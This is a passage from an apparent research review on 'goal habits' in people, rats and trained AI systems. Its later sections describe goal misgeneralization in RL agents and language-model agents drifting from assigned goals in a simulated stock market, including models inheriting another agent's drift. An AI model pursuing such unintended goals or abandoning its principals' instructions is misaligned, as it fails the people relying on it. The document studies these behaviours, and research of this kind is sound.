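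Researchers who remove payment too early can therefore mistake learning progress for a goal habit, since a participant who keeps solving a puzzle after the money stops may still be improving. The usual remedy is to train people until their performance levels off, but even then, removing the money does not remove every reward. In 2023, Molinaro and Collins emphasized that the goal a person adopts affects what they experience as rewarding. Ballard and colleagues likewise suggest that reaching a goal probably acts as a reward alongside money or food. Because succeeding still feels good, a cached value might last longer without payment than the formula with r set to 0 implies.

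Learning progress cannot explain Ballard and colleagues' main result, since participants did not choose the rules and did not improve faster on the rewarded one. It is a stronger alternative explanation when people choose their own goals, especially if the most rewarding goal is also the one they have most recently begun to master. But like Gershman's proposal, it has trouble explaining why people keep pursuing goals they mastered long ago.

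### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test of goal habits should let people choose their goals, reward one goal more than the other for a long time, and require a new plan on every trial. Participants could play a game in which they travel to one of two towns on a map. Different roads would be open each time, so no fixed sequence of moves would work. Participants would name a town before seeing the roads, so the researchers would know their goal before they began to plan. Over several days, reaching town A would earn 8 points and reaching town B would earn 5, until participants reached both towns equally well and stopped improving.

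The experimenter would then announce that A was now permanently worth 2 points, and check that everyone understood. The game would hide all earnings from then until the end, as in a devaluation test. Each choice of A would earn 3 points less than a choice of B. Other participants would instead learn, when halfway to A, that B was now worth 10 points instead of 5. A third group would be told of no change, but a new town C, worth as much as B, would open in an unfamiliar area.

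| Explanation | A falls to 2 before the trip | B rises to 10 halfway to A | C opens and pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal habit | Keeps choosing A | Continues to A and chooses it again next time | Keeps choosing A |
| Commitment | Chooses B | Continues to A, then chooses B next time | Has no special reason to choose C |
| Learning progress | Has no special reason to choose A | Has no special reason to continue to A | Chooses C until progress slows |

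The first column separates a goal habit most clearly from the other explanations. Under the choice rule used earlier, people who choose by cached values of 8 and 5 would pick A about 95% of the time, while people who use the announced values of 2 and 5 would pick it about 5% of the time. If participants who stick with A have a goal habit, they should also plan good routes to it on whatever roads are open. If they don't plan good routes, they may have formed a habit of taking particular roads, or may have stopped trying.

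To separate reward from repetition, the experimenter could send another group to A just as often, with both towns giving 5 points during training. If repetition is enough to build the habit, this group should still favor A after the same announcement that A gives 2. If only the group that earned more at A favors it, reward must matter too.

With plenty of time, most people would probably choose B, just as most people in the dental surgery experiment chose suitable foods. The test should therefore include trials on which participants have only about half a second to name a town. A hurried person might pick A because they have confused the old payment with the new one, which would be a memory lapse rather than a habit. To measure such lapses, the experimenter could tell another group the original payments without letting them travel to the towns, then announce the change. If this group picked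 A under time pressure as often as the people who had travelled, the mistake would not require any history of pursuing the goal. A habit should appear mainly in people who have made the trip, and should get stronger the more often the trip has paid.

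## Goals set off by cues

Someone who has just eaten dinner smells fresh bread from a bakery and looks for the way in. The smell may have set a goal that the person would have rejected after a moment's thought. If the hybrid is right, a cue should be able to set a goal without the person judging what the goal is currently worth, and the person should then pursue it flexibly, perhaps by trying the side entrance when the front door is locked. Most research on cues has tested only one of these claims at a time.

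### How a cue prompts an action

Experimenters study the effect of cues with a procedure called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever it does. In instrumental learning, it learns that its own action produces an outcome. A rat might first learn that one tone comes before food pellets and another before sugar water. Later, with no tones playing, it learns that pressing a lever earns pellets and pulling a chain earns sugar water. Finally, the experimenter plays the tones while both actions are available, without giving either reward.

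A tone that has been paired with pellets makes a rat press a lever that used to produce pellets more often. The rat has never earned anything by pressing the lever during the tone, so reward can't have linked pressing directly to the tone. More likely, the tone makes the rat think of pellets, and that thought prompts it to press the lever. A cue can also make an animal work harder for other rewards, but only the effect specific to one outcome resembles setting a goal.

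If the tone sets a goal regardless of its value, it should still increase lever pressing after the pellets have become unattractive. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers paired one of two foods with a toxin, and rats learned to avoid it. The rats then worked less for that food overall, but its cue increased their effort as much as before.

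Hogarth and Chase found a similar pattern in smokers in 2011. Participants pressed one key for tobacco and another for chocolate, then read health warnings about one of the two. The warnings against smoking made them choose tobacco less often overall, but seeing a picture of a cigarette still made them choose it more often, by as much as it had without the warnings.

*Goal-directed and transfer-cue-elicited drug-seeking are dissociated by drug preload* (Hogarth, 2012) repeated the test with 96 smokers and a different kind of devaluation. On each of 64 training trials, participants chose between a key that could win a quarter of a cigarette and one that could win a quarter of a chocolate bar. Half the participants then took a nicotine nasal spray, and the others ate as much as they could of 147 grams of chocolate. Afterward, both groups kept choosing between the keys without seeing what they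 had won, and on some trials a picture of a cigarette or of chocolate appeared before the choice.

People who had eaten the chocolate chose it less. The spray made light smokers with little desire to smoke choose tobacco less, but it made heavier smokers choose it more. Seeing a picture of a reward still made people more likely to choose that reward, and Hogarth found no sign that the size of this effect depended on the treatment or on how heavily people smoked.

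He concludes that two separate influences add together: how much the person currently wants the reward and how likely the picture makes it seem. In a made-up example, a person chooses chocolate 50% of the time without a picture and 70% of the time with one. After a large helping of chocolate, these figures might fall to 35% and 55%. The picture still adds 20 percentage points, but both figures are lower, so how much the person wants chocolate still affects the decision. A simple version of the hybrid predicts no immediate drop.

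The effect of the pictures in these studies depended on what smokers had learned outside the laboratory. In *Working for food you don't desire*, Watson and colleagues (2014) instead paired cues with chocolate or popcorn in the laboratory. Participants who had eaten their fill of one food worked less for it when no cue was present, but its cue still made them work harder for it. *Triggering Avoidance*, a later experiment with unpleasant outcomes, found that devaluation didn't change the effect of cues on avoidance either, even after extra training.

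### When a cue loses its effect

As in the snack studies of habit, the devalued food or tobacco in these experiments may have kept some value. Eder and Dignath noticed that cues tended to lose their effect when researchers made an outcome completely worthless. In a study by Allman and colleagues, participants earned two invented currencies. After they heard that one had collapsed, the symbol for that currency no longer made them work for it.

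Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, confirmed this in a preregistered experiment with 41 people. Participants learned which of three currencies each company traded in and, separately, which button earned each currency. At first, seeing a company's logo made them press the matching button more. Then an alert announced that a financial crisis had made one currency worthless. While a neutral logo was on the screen, presses for that currency fell from an average of 9.7 per eight seconds to 1.1. The logo of the company that traded in it no longer had a detectable effect, although the data don't rule out a small one. The logos for the other two currencies worked as well as before.

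Eder and colleagues had expected that the logo would still set the old goal and that people would suppress it. They therefore predicted more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region associated with deciding how much mental control to exert, but activity there fell. They infer that participants took the currency's present value into account and did not have to work harder to resist the cue. Activity in one region is weak evidence about what people were thinking, but this result does not support the idea that they had to suppress the old goal.

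A cue can also lose its effect when the drink it signals is completely devalued. In two experiments, Eder and Dignath spoiled one of two lemonades with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink what they earned soon afterward, the cue for the spoiled lemonade stopped increasing their efforts. When they could take their bottles home, the cue lost its effect at first but regained it in the second half of the test. People seem to use what they know about an outcome's worth more consistently when they are about to experience it.

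When researchers doubled the value of one currency, its cue did not become more powerful. Cached goal values, which change only through experience, would predict this, but not the immediate change after a currency collapses. Eder and Dignath explain the difference by proposing that people follow an easy default until the benefit of overriding it exceeds the effort. They have a reason to override it when a currency becomes worthless, but not when its value doubles. On this view, a cue can set a goal without people judging the goal's worth when little is at stake, but they override the cue when following it would clearly be a waste.

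The results in rats are also less uniform than they once seemed. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, Panayi and Killcross (2022) found that letting rats eat their fill of a particular food did weaken the effect of its cue. They suggest that the rats had become used to the food's taste and smell, which would make it harder for the cue to bring the food to mind. If so, the food's loss of value may not be what weakened the cue's effect.

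### Why a cued response is not yet a plan

Even if a cue set off a goal with no regard to its present worth, that would provide only the habit half of the hybrid. In Hogarth's experiment, smokers had pressed both keys dozens of times, so a smoker who saw a picture of chocolate could press the left key just by remembering that it goes with chocolate. A planner would work out what each key leads to now.

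Telling participants that the keys have swapped rewards would separate the two, much like redirecting an action in the four-action task. A harder test would require participants to take several steps they have never taken before.

Some of the effect of cues depends on reasoning. In one experiment that Eder and Dignath describe, researchers told participants that each cue would show which action would *not* earn a reward, and participants then favored the other action. When participants in a follow-up study also had to do a demanding mental task, this reversed effect disappeared, but the ordinary effect of cues remained. Apparently, people can follow a cue with little thought but need to think to use it in a new way. These experiments don't test whether the thinking comes after the cue has set the goal, as the hybrid requires.

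### Situations that activate goals

The social psychologist John Bargh made a stronger claim about cues in 1990. He proposed that when a person repeatedly chooses the same goal in the same situation, the situation comes to activate the goal without a conscious choice. Once active, this "auto-motive", as he called it, is supposed to guide behavior much as a deliberately chosen goal would, so the person still adjusts to obstacles. His proposal is close to the hybrid, except that repeated choice builds the link between situation and goal, and reward has no special role.

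Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) tested whether cues can set off goals in *The Automated Will*. Participants searched for words in a puzzle, and some were given a puzzle that included words about achievement, such as "win" and "strive". In one of the experiments, participants then had three minutes to make as many words as they could from letter tiles. The experimenter left the room and later told them over an intercom to stop, while a hidden camera recorded what they did. Among people who had seen the achievement words, 57% kept working after the signal, compared with 22% of the others.

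The participants had kept pursuing the goal after it could no longer help them. But the experimenter had given everyone the task, so the achievement words may have made people try harder at an existing goal rather than adopt a new one. The participants also needed no new method, because they just kept making words. *Automatic and Flexible* (Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman, 2009) tested for flexibility with a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. People who had seen achievement words adjusted better to the changes. This is closer to flexible pursuit, though noticing that a rule has changed is simpler than planning a sequence of steps.

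Of two other works often cited for automatic goals, one shows habit supplying the means instead of the goal, and the other still gives the goal's value a role. *Habits as Knowledge Structures* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2000) found that students who regularly traveled by bicycle were quicker to link a destination with cycling, but only after reading about a reason to travel. The goal brought the usual means to mind, whereas in the hybrid the situation brings the goal to mind and the person works out the means. *The Unconscious Will* (Custers and Aarts, 2010), a review, argues that people begin to pursue a goal outside awareness when a cue activates the idea of it together with a positive feeling. That feeling could work like a cached value if it came from past reward and lagged behind the goal's real worth.

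Researchers have had trouble repeating some of these results. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce the finding that achievement words improve performance on a later task. They found no effect with 98 participants, or with another 66 when they added a delay that was supposed to strengthen it. A much larger project led by O'Donnell and Nelson (2018) tested a related claim, that thinking about professors improves trivia scores. Across 23 laboratories, scores differed by 0.14 percentage points. That experiment concerned stereotypes rather than goals, but used a similar method and belonged to the same body of research.

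Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, are more favorable. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 352 effects of showing people words related to actions or goals. The average effect was about 0.35 standard deviations, so about 60% of the time, a person who had seen the words would show more of the behavior than a person who hadn't. Dai and colleagues (2023) found a similar average, 0.37, in a larger analysis. Both teams found that correcting for unpublished results made little difference. But such corrections can't fully make up for selective reporting within studies, so direct replications are a better guide to any particular effect. Words probably influence behavior a little on average, but the most dramatic demonstrations remain uncertain.

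Even if the average effect is real, it doesn't show that cues can set goals people currently have no reason to pursue. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when people valued the goal more. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna reported in 2002 that words about thirst, shown too briefly to notice, made people drink more only if they were already thirsty. A goal selector that takes thirst into account could produce this result.

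### New puzzles for the same drug

Experiments on addiction can hold the goal fixed while the means of reaching it keep changing. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, observe that people who are addicted to a drug often need ingenuity to find money, a seller and a deal. Most animal experiments instead require the same lever press over and over, which encourages action habits.

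Researchers gave 34 rats a new puzzle every day for 20 days. Each cage contained a wheel, a lever and a hole for the rat's nose. On one day, for example, a rat had to press the lever exactly four times and then turn the wheel twice. A tone marked the end of each part, and a mistake sent the rat back to the beginning. A rat that solved the puzzle got five minutes of access to a second lever, which delivered cocaine, and then had to wait 25 minutes. The rats had up to ten trials a day.

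The rats improved at the puzzles during each day's session, but even at the end they responded correctly only about 45% of the time, and they started each new day no better than the last. They still worked at the puzzles faster and took more cocaine over the weeks. After the training, they would work harder for each dose. Five of the 15 rats that completed all the tests met at least two of three criteria for addiction-like behavior. These five had not stood out at the start, but by the end they put up with stronger electric shocks to get the drug.

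Singer and colleagues also blocked dopamine in two brain regions. Blocking it in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reduced the rats' efforts to reach the drug. In the dorsolateral striatum, whose loss keeps well-trained rats sensitive to devaluation, a low dose of the blocker increased their efforts and a high dose had no effect. Singer and colleagues conclude that rats can develop addiction-like behavior without drug-seeking habits.

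When Singer and colleagues presented the work, some listeners suggested that the rats might "get into the habit" of solving puzzles. The researchers reply that this is the everyday sense of "habit", whereas psychologists mean a fixed response to a stimulus. Their reply rules out an action habit, but the rats could still have had a goal habit, choosing cocaine by its cached value and then looking for whatever sequence worked that day.

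The experiment doesn't show whether they did, because the researchers didn't devalue the cocaine. They did devalue food for twelve other rats, which solved similar puzzles for pellets for about 20 days and then ate their fill before a test without rewards. These rats worked less on the puzzles, which suggests that they took the food's current value into account. The study provides no evidence that cocaine differs from food in this respect, though it might.

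It is also unclear how much the rats planned. A rat could solve each puzzle by trying actions and repeating whatever produced a tone, which requires only quick learning from feedback. When the researchers turned off the tones for one session, the rats tested almost stopped trying. A rat that kept responding could also reach the cocaine without solving the puzzle, because after 10 or 15 minutes its next response opened the way regardless. The rats were clearly more flexible than rats pressing a single lever, but planning would require predicting what an untried sequence would do.

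### Habit or choice in addiction

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) goes further than Singer and colleagues, arguing that people with addictions mostly choose drugs because they expect them to be worth a lot, especially when they feel bad. More dependent people are willing to pay more for a drug and choose it more often over alternatives. They also respond to changes in the drug's value. Smokers who have just smoked, taken nicotine or read a health warning tend to choose tobacco less often right away, even before they try it again.

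Hogarth counted 11 devaluation tests in people who used drugs. Eight found no sign that drug use or more severe dependence made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the other three, the less sensitive participants also knew less about which actions and pictures went with which outcomes. Hogarth suspects they paid little attention to the task, which would make their choices look habitual. Only three of the 11 tests, all with young adult smokers, devalued a drug itself. The rest used food, drinks, pictures worth points, or shocks. The 11 tests are therefore better evidence about a general tendency toward habit than about whether a severely addicted person keeps seeking a drug that has lost its value.

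Some ways of changing a drug's value also test the hybrid better than others. Smokers have often felt low or just finished a cigarette, so a goal selector could already have stored values for those states. Hogarth describes an experiment in which smokers who had just smoked chose tobacco more after the researchers made them feel worse. They may have worked out that a cigarette would help, or they may have had a high cached value for smoking when sad. A health warning is a clearer test because reading one gives the smoker no new experience of smoking. The immediate drop in tobacco choice after a warning suggests that people reconsider what the goal is worth.

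Hogarth acknowledges four experiments that support the habit theory, in which rats kept working for a devalued drug but not for devalued food. He thinks they have little bearing on human addiction, because rats usually stop as soon as their efforts produce the devalued drug again, and because drug seeking tends to stay sensitive to devaluation when rats can choose between two rewards. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* links habits to continued cocaine taking despite shocks. Hogarth attributes this persistence to the high value these rats place on the drug.

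Researchers still dispute whether compulsion explains addiction. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, argue that definitions of compulsion drawn mainly from animal experiments don't capture what clinicians see in patients. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that Heinz and colleagues emphasize differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder but leave out much that the two share.

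Both sides mostly ask whether a person or animal seeks a drug by habit or because of its present value. The hybrid adds a third possibility, that a person may be very ingenious in getting a drug they would no longer choose if they reconsidered, so ingenuity alone doesn't favor Hogarth's view over the hybrid. To tell the two views apart, an experimenter would need to devalue the cocaine after weeks of puzzles and then give the rats a new puzzle without any drug. Such a test may be practical, because researchers can devalue cocaine for rats like those in the study of punishment resistance by letting them take their fill. Rats that kept working out the new puzzle would have a persistent goal and flexible means, provided they had never faced a puzzle when sated with cocaine before.

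None of the cases so far meets both conditions.

| Case | Does the cue or habit set the goal regardless of its present worth? | Is the pursuit flexible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cued key presses after a large meal or a health warning | Partly: the cue's effect survives, but people choose the reward less overall | Not shown; both keys are well practiced |
| Cued key presses after a currency collapses | No | Not shown |
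| Goals activated by words | Not shown; effects are stronger for goals that people value | Some evidence, but replication is uncertain |
| Rats solving new puzzles for food | No; they work less when full | Yes, though perhaps by trial and error |
| Rats solving new puzzles for cocaine | Not tested | Yes, though perhaps by trial and error |

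## Trained AI systems that plan well toward unintended goals

Some parts of the hybrid are easier to study in trained AI systems than in people. Researchers know every reward a system received in training, can test it in new situations, and can read and change the numbers it computes while choosing an action. In a new situation, a system with the hybrid's structure and a bad goal would take up that unintended goal because of some feature of the situation, and would pursue it competently.

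Competence alone doesn't show that a system is planning toward an unintended goal. Most of the systems below use a neural network to turn an input, such as a picture of a game screen, into probabilities for each action. Researchers call this mapping from situations to actions a policy. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An agent can follow a learned policy skillfully without ever predicting where its actions will lead.

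### Managers that set goals for workers

Some engineers design systems with one part that sets goals and another that reaches them. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in 1993, a manager uses the environment's reward to learn which goals to set, and a worker gets a separate reward for reaching them. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues used this idea to build a neural network that plays video games.

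Each goal in their system is a direction of change in the network's internal description of the game, more like "head east" than "go to the café". The worker's extra reward depends on the angle between this direction and the direction the game has actually moved, averaged over the last ten steps. The reward is 1 for a perfect match, about 0.71 if the goal is east and the worker moves northeast, and 0 for movement at right angles to the goal. Unlike in Dayan and Hinton's version, the worker also receives the game's own reward.

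Neither the worker nor the manager plans. The worker has a learned policy that takes the screen and the manager's goal as inputs and gives a probability for each action. The manager learns from reward which goal to set in each situation, much like the hybrid's goal selector, but it assigns credit differently. When a stretch of play brings more reward than expected, training shifts the manager's goal toward the direction the game moved, whatever goal it had set. In the four-action task, such a manager would respond to a large reward on green by aiming for green, whereas Cushman and Morris's participants tended to aim again for the color they had been trying to reach.

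*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, an agent that adds a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. Every eight steps, Director's manager sets a new goal, a state for the worker to reach. The manager picks each goal by filling in a code with eight positions and eight options for each, which allows about 17 million goals. It produces the goal directly from the current situation, without comparing the possible goals.

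Despite the paper's title, Director's worker follows a learned policy too. During training, the agent uses its world model to imagine sequences of states and rewards, and both manager and worker learn from them, much as a DYNA agent does. When Director acts, the worker does not search ahead for a route to the goal. Director therefore plans in the sense that its training uses predictions, but it lacks the hybrid's planner.

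Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes with a four-legged robot that saw only through its own camera and earned reward only at the destination. Director learned to reach the destination in all four, while a similar agent without a manager to set goals succeeded only in the smallest. The researchers could also turn the manager's goals into pictures. In a survival game called Crafter, the manager first set goals that showed wood and tools in the inventory, and at nightfall it set goals that showed a cave or a small island where the agent could hide, so the situation affected which goals it set. These goals weren't unintended, because the designers meant the manager to find its own intermediate goals and the ones it found served the task. The tests also took place in the environments where Director had trained.

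Later systems combine learning and planning in other ways. *Forecaster* (2023) reverses the hybrid by having its manager plan with a world model and its worker learn to carry out each goal. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), both levels plan. The upper level searches for a sequence of large steps toward a given destination, and the lower level searches for actions that reach the first intermediate state. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) keeps this lower planner but replaces the upper search with a small trained network that guides the choice of the next intermediate goal.

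| System | How it sets goals | How it finds the means |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal networks | Learned policy | Learned policy |
| Director | Learned policy | Learned policy |
| *Forecaster* | Planning | Learned policy |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Planning | Planning |
| Xiang and Liu's system | Trained network, without search | Planning |

Xiang and Liu's system is the closest of these to the hybrid. On three of four simulated control tasks, it succeeded more often than the version that searched at both levels, by 19 to 36 percentage points, and it matched that version on the fourth. It also solved the upper level's problem more than 100 times as fast, which supports the argument that setting goals without search saves a lot of computation. The whole system ran only 1.28 to 4.39 times as fast, presumably because the lower level still has to search. However, someone outside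 the system supplies the final destination, and the trained network learns from recorded runs, not from reward. It has no cached values, so it doesn't choose goals by habit in the sense used here.

### Skill that survives while the goal goes wrong

Unintended goals have appeared in simpler agents without a separate manager. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games and then changed one feature of each game. An agent that does badly after such a change may have lost its skill and started running into walls, or it may have kept its skill but behave as though it were pursuing a different reward. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization.

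In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but because reaching the coin had always coincided with reaching the end, it did not favor learning one goal over the other.

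A little variety in training helps agents learn the intended goal. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more reliably. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

The CoinRun agent contains something much like a cached value. It was trained with an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had been using the critic's estimates to choose its destination, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead,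 it kept running all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's estimates shaped the actor during training, but the actor learned something closer to "move right" and didn't use those estimates when it acted.

The CoinRun agent competently pursued an unintended goal, but this doesn't show that it planned, since running right and jumping at obstacles might have been enough. Its situation also didn't seem to determine which goal it pursued, because it generally ran right wherever the coin was.

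In a game with keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The training method discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a detour that delays opening a chest by 250 steps makes the reward worth about 22% less. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game. The goals of collecting keys and opening chests lead to nearly the same behavior in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but usually to different behavior in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

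Collecting a key had never earned a reward by itself, but the agent seems to have learned to treat keys as a goal rather than a means. It occasionally even spent the rest of a level trying to reach the pictures of already collected keys that the game shows at the top of the screen.

Whether a goal is unintended depends on what the designers had in mind. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but not if they wanted it to find yellow things, and the training levels fit both goals.

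Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path to tell whether it has the wrong goal or no goal at all. Either the agent is heading for some square of a grid, or it is following a fixed rule that chooses its next move based on what is directly in front of it. They tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, while a mostly aimless path had a probability of 0.067. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers had to judge the goals in the video games from behavior.

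Unlike a person with a goal habit, these agents had stopped learning by the time of the test. The CoinRun agent's weights stayed fixed, so it would treat the thousandth misplaced coin like the first. Its persistence shows which goal it had learned, but not how long it would keep that goal if it continued learning.

### A maze network with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in or near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and headed for the corner in others.

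To find out what determined whether the network went to the cheese or the corner, the researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the distance from the split to the cheese along the maze's paths. The layout of the maze therefore partly determined which goal the network pursued.

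The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped to predict the network's choice even after the researchers took the path length into account. The agent can't walk through walls, so only the path length affects how soon it reaches the cheese. The researchers conclude that cheese that looks close activates the pursuit of cheese. A selector based only on the worth of each goal and the effort of reaching it would not use the straight-line distance.

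Mini and colleagues then looked for the goal inside the network. Partway through its computation, the network produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called activations. In 11 of these grids, the positive values marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in those grids with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

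Changing a single activation out of 32,768 could redirect the network. The researchers removed the cheese, raised one activation at the position corresponding to a chosen square in the maze, and measured the average probability the network gave to each step on the direct path there. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all possible destinations was 0.647. Editing all 11 grids raised it to 0.695, and putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. These averages include squares the network tends to pass through anyway, and the edits worked less well for squares far from its usual route to the corner.

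The edits reveal a separation like the one between the hybrid's selector and planner. The researchers changed only the destination, and the rest of the network could often find the way to it. The edits don't show how it did this. It might have compared routes or just recognized familiar patterns of walls. There is also no evidence that the network stores a value for each goal and compares those values. The cheese and the corner had coincided in training, so past reward could have led the network to pursue either one.

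### Planning without a built-in planner

The CoinRun and maze agents learned by model-free methods. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that such training doesn't rule out planning. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Looking ahead helps because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game, but its network has a memory that it updates three times before each move.

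Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the puzzle, so the network had computed much of its later behavior in advance.

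The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended some routes forward from a box and others backward from a target, often at the same time. In some puzzles, it replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one, or reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans that the probes read from the network improved. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists largely of examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans.

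The researchers also tested whether the plans affect what the agent does. They prepared 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and edited the activations to represent the short route as unused and the long one as planned. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases. In another 200 levels, the researchers edited the planned route of a box. These edits worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

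A model-free method can produce a planner because "model-free" describes only how the network learns. Learning can only raise or lower the café walker's cached values, but a neural network computes its output in many steps, and training adjusts the weights in all of them to make rewarded actions more likely. If looking ahead brings more reward, training can strengthen a computation that looks ahead, even though nobody programmed one. Sokoban favors such a computation because an agent that had to store a separate value for every arrangement would learn very little from each puzzle. Four boxes can stand on 64 squares in 635,376 ways, even before counting the positions of the player, the targets and the walls.

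Director is the opposite case, since its training uses a model of the world but its worker acts by a learned policy. Researchers therefore can't tell from the training method whether a system plans, and have to examine what it computes or change the situation and see how it responds. Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban agent making new plans when walls appeared or vanished, as the hybrid's planner would.

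They also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Nobody has examined the CoinRun and maze networks in this way, so it is unknown whether they plan. The Sokoban agent's planning served the goal its designers intended.

### Goals that language models take from context

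A language model, a network that learns to continue text, can act as an agent when software lets it use tools. It usually gets its goal from written instructions. Its actions depend on its context, which is everything it has read and written during the task, so its goal could change partway through without any change to its weights.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far four language models drifted from an assigned goal in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of an investment fund, and the agent had to choose between stocks that served that goal and stocks that served another, such as profit. The researchers calculated goal drift as the drop, relative to an undisturbed run, in the share of its money that the agent put into stocks serving the assigned goal. A drop from 80% to 60% was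 a goal drift of 0.2.

In one version, emails and news articles pressured the agent to favor the other goal but never told it to switch. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to make profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Firmly telling the agent to ignore everything but its assigned goal reduced the drift considerably.

Another version comes closer to testing for goal habits. Agents had to pursue profit for a time as a step toward cutting emissions, and then return to cutting them. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents kept favoring profit afterward. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes held on to a few it should have sold.

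Reward can't have produced this persistence, because the agents' weights didn't change. To test whether the agents had lost track of distant instructions, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message, and drift was mostly much lower. When they kept the rounds but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The agents apparently tended to continue whatever pattern of responses they found in the context. This resembles the account of habit as repetition more than the account based on cached value. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and repetition might strengthen particular actions without changing the goal.

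The agents' reports suggest that the goal sometimes changed. When asked about their goal at the end of runs that combined a profit phase with pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named one that departed from its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But an agent could also have inferred the goal it named from its recent purchases, which were still in its context.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, most of them from 2025. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal over 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted, with the record of GPT-4o mini's trades in its context. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.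 When the record also included a temporary goal that had lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds.

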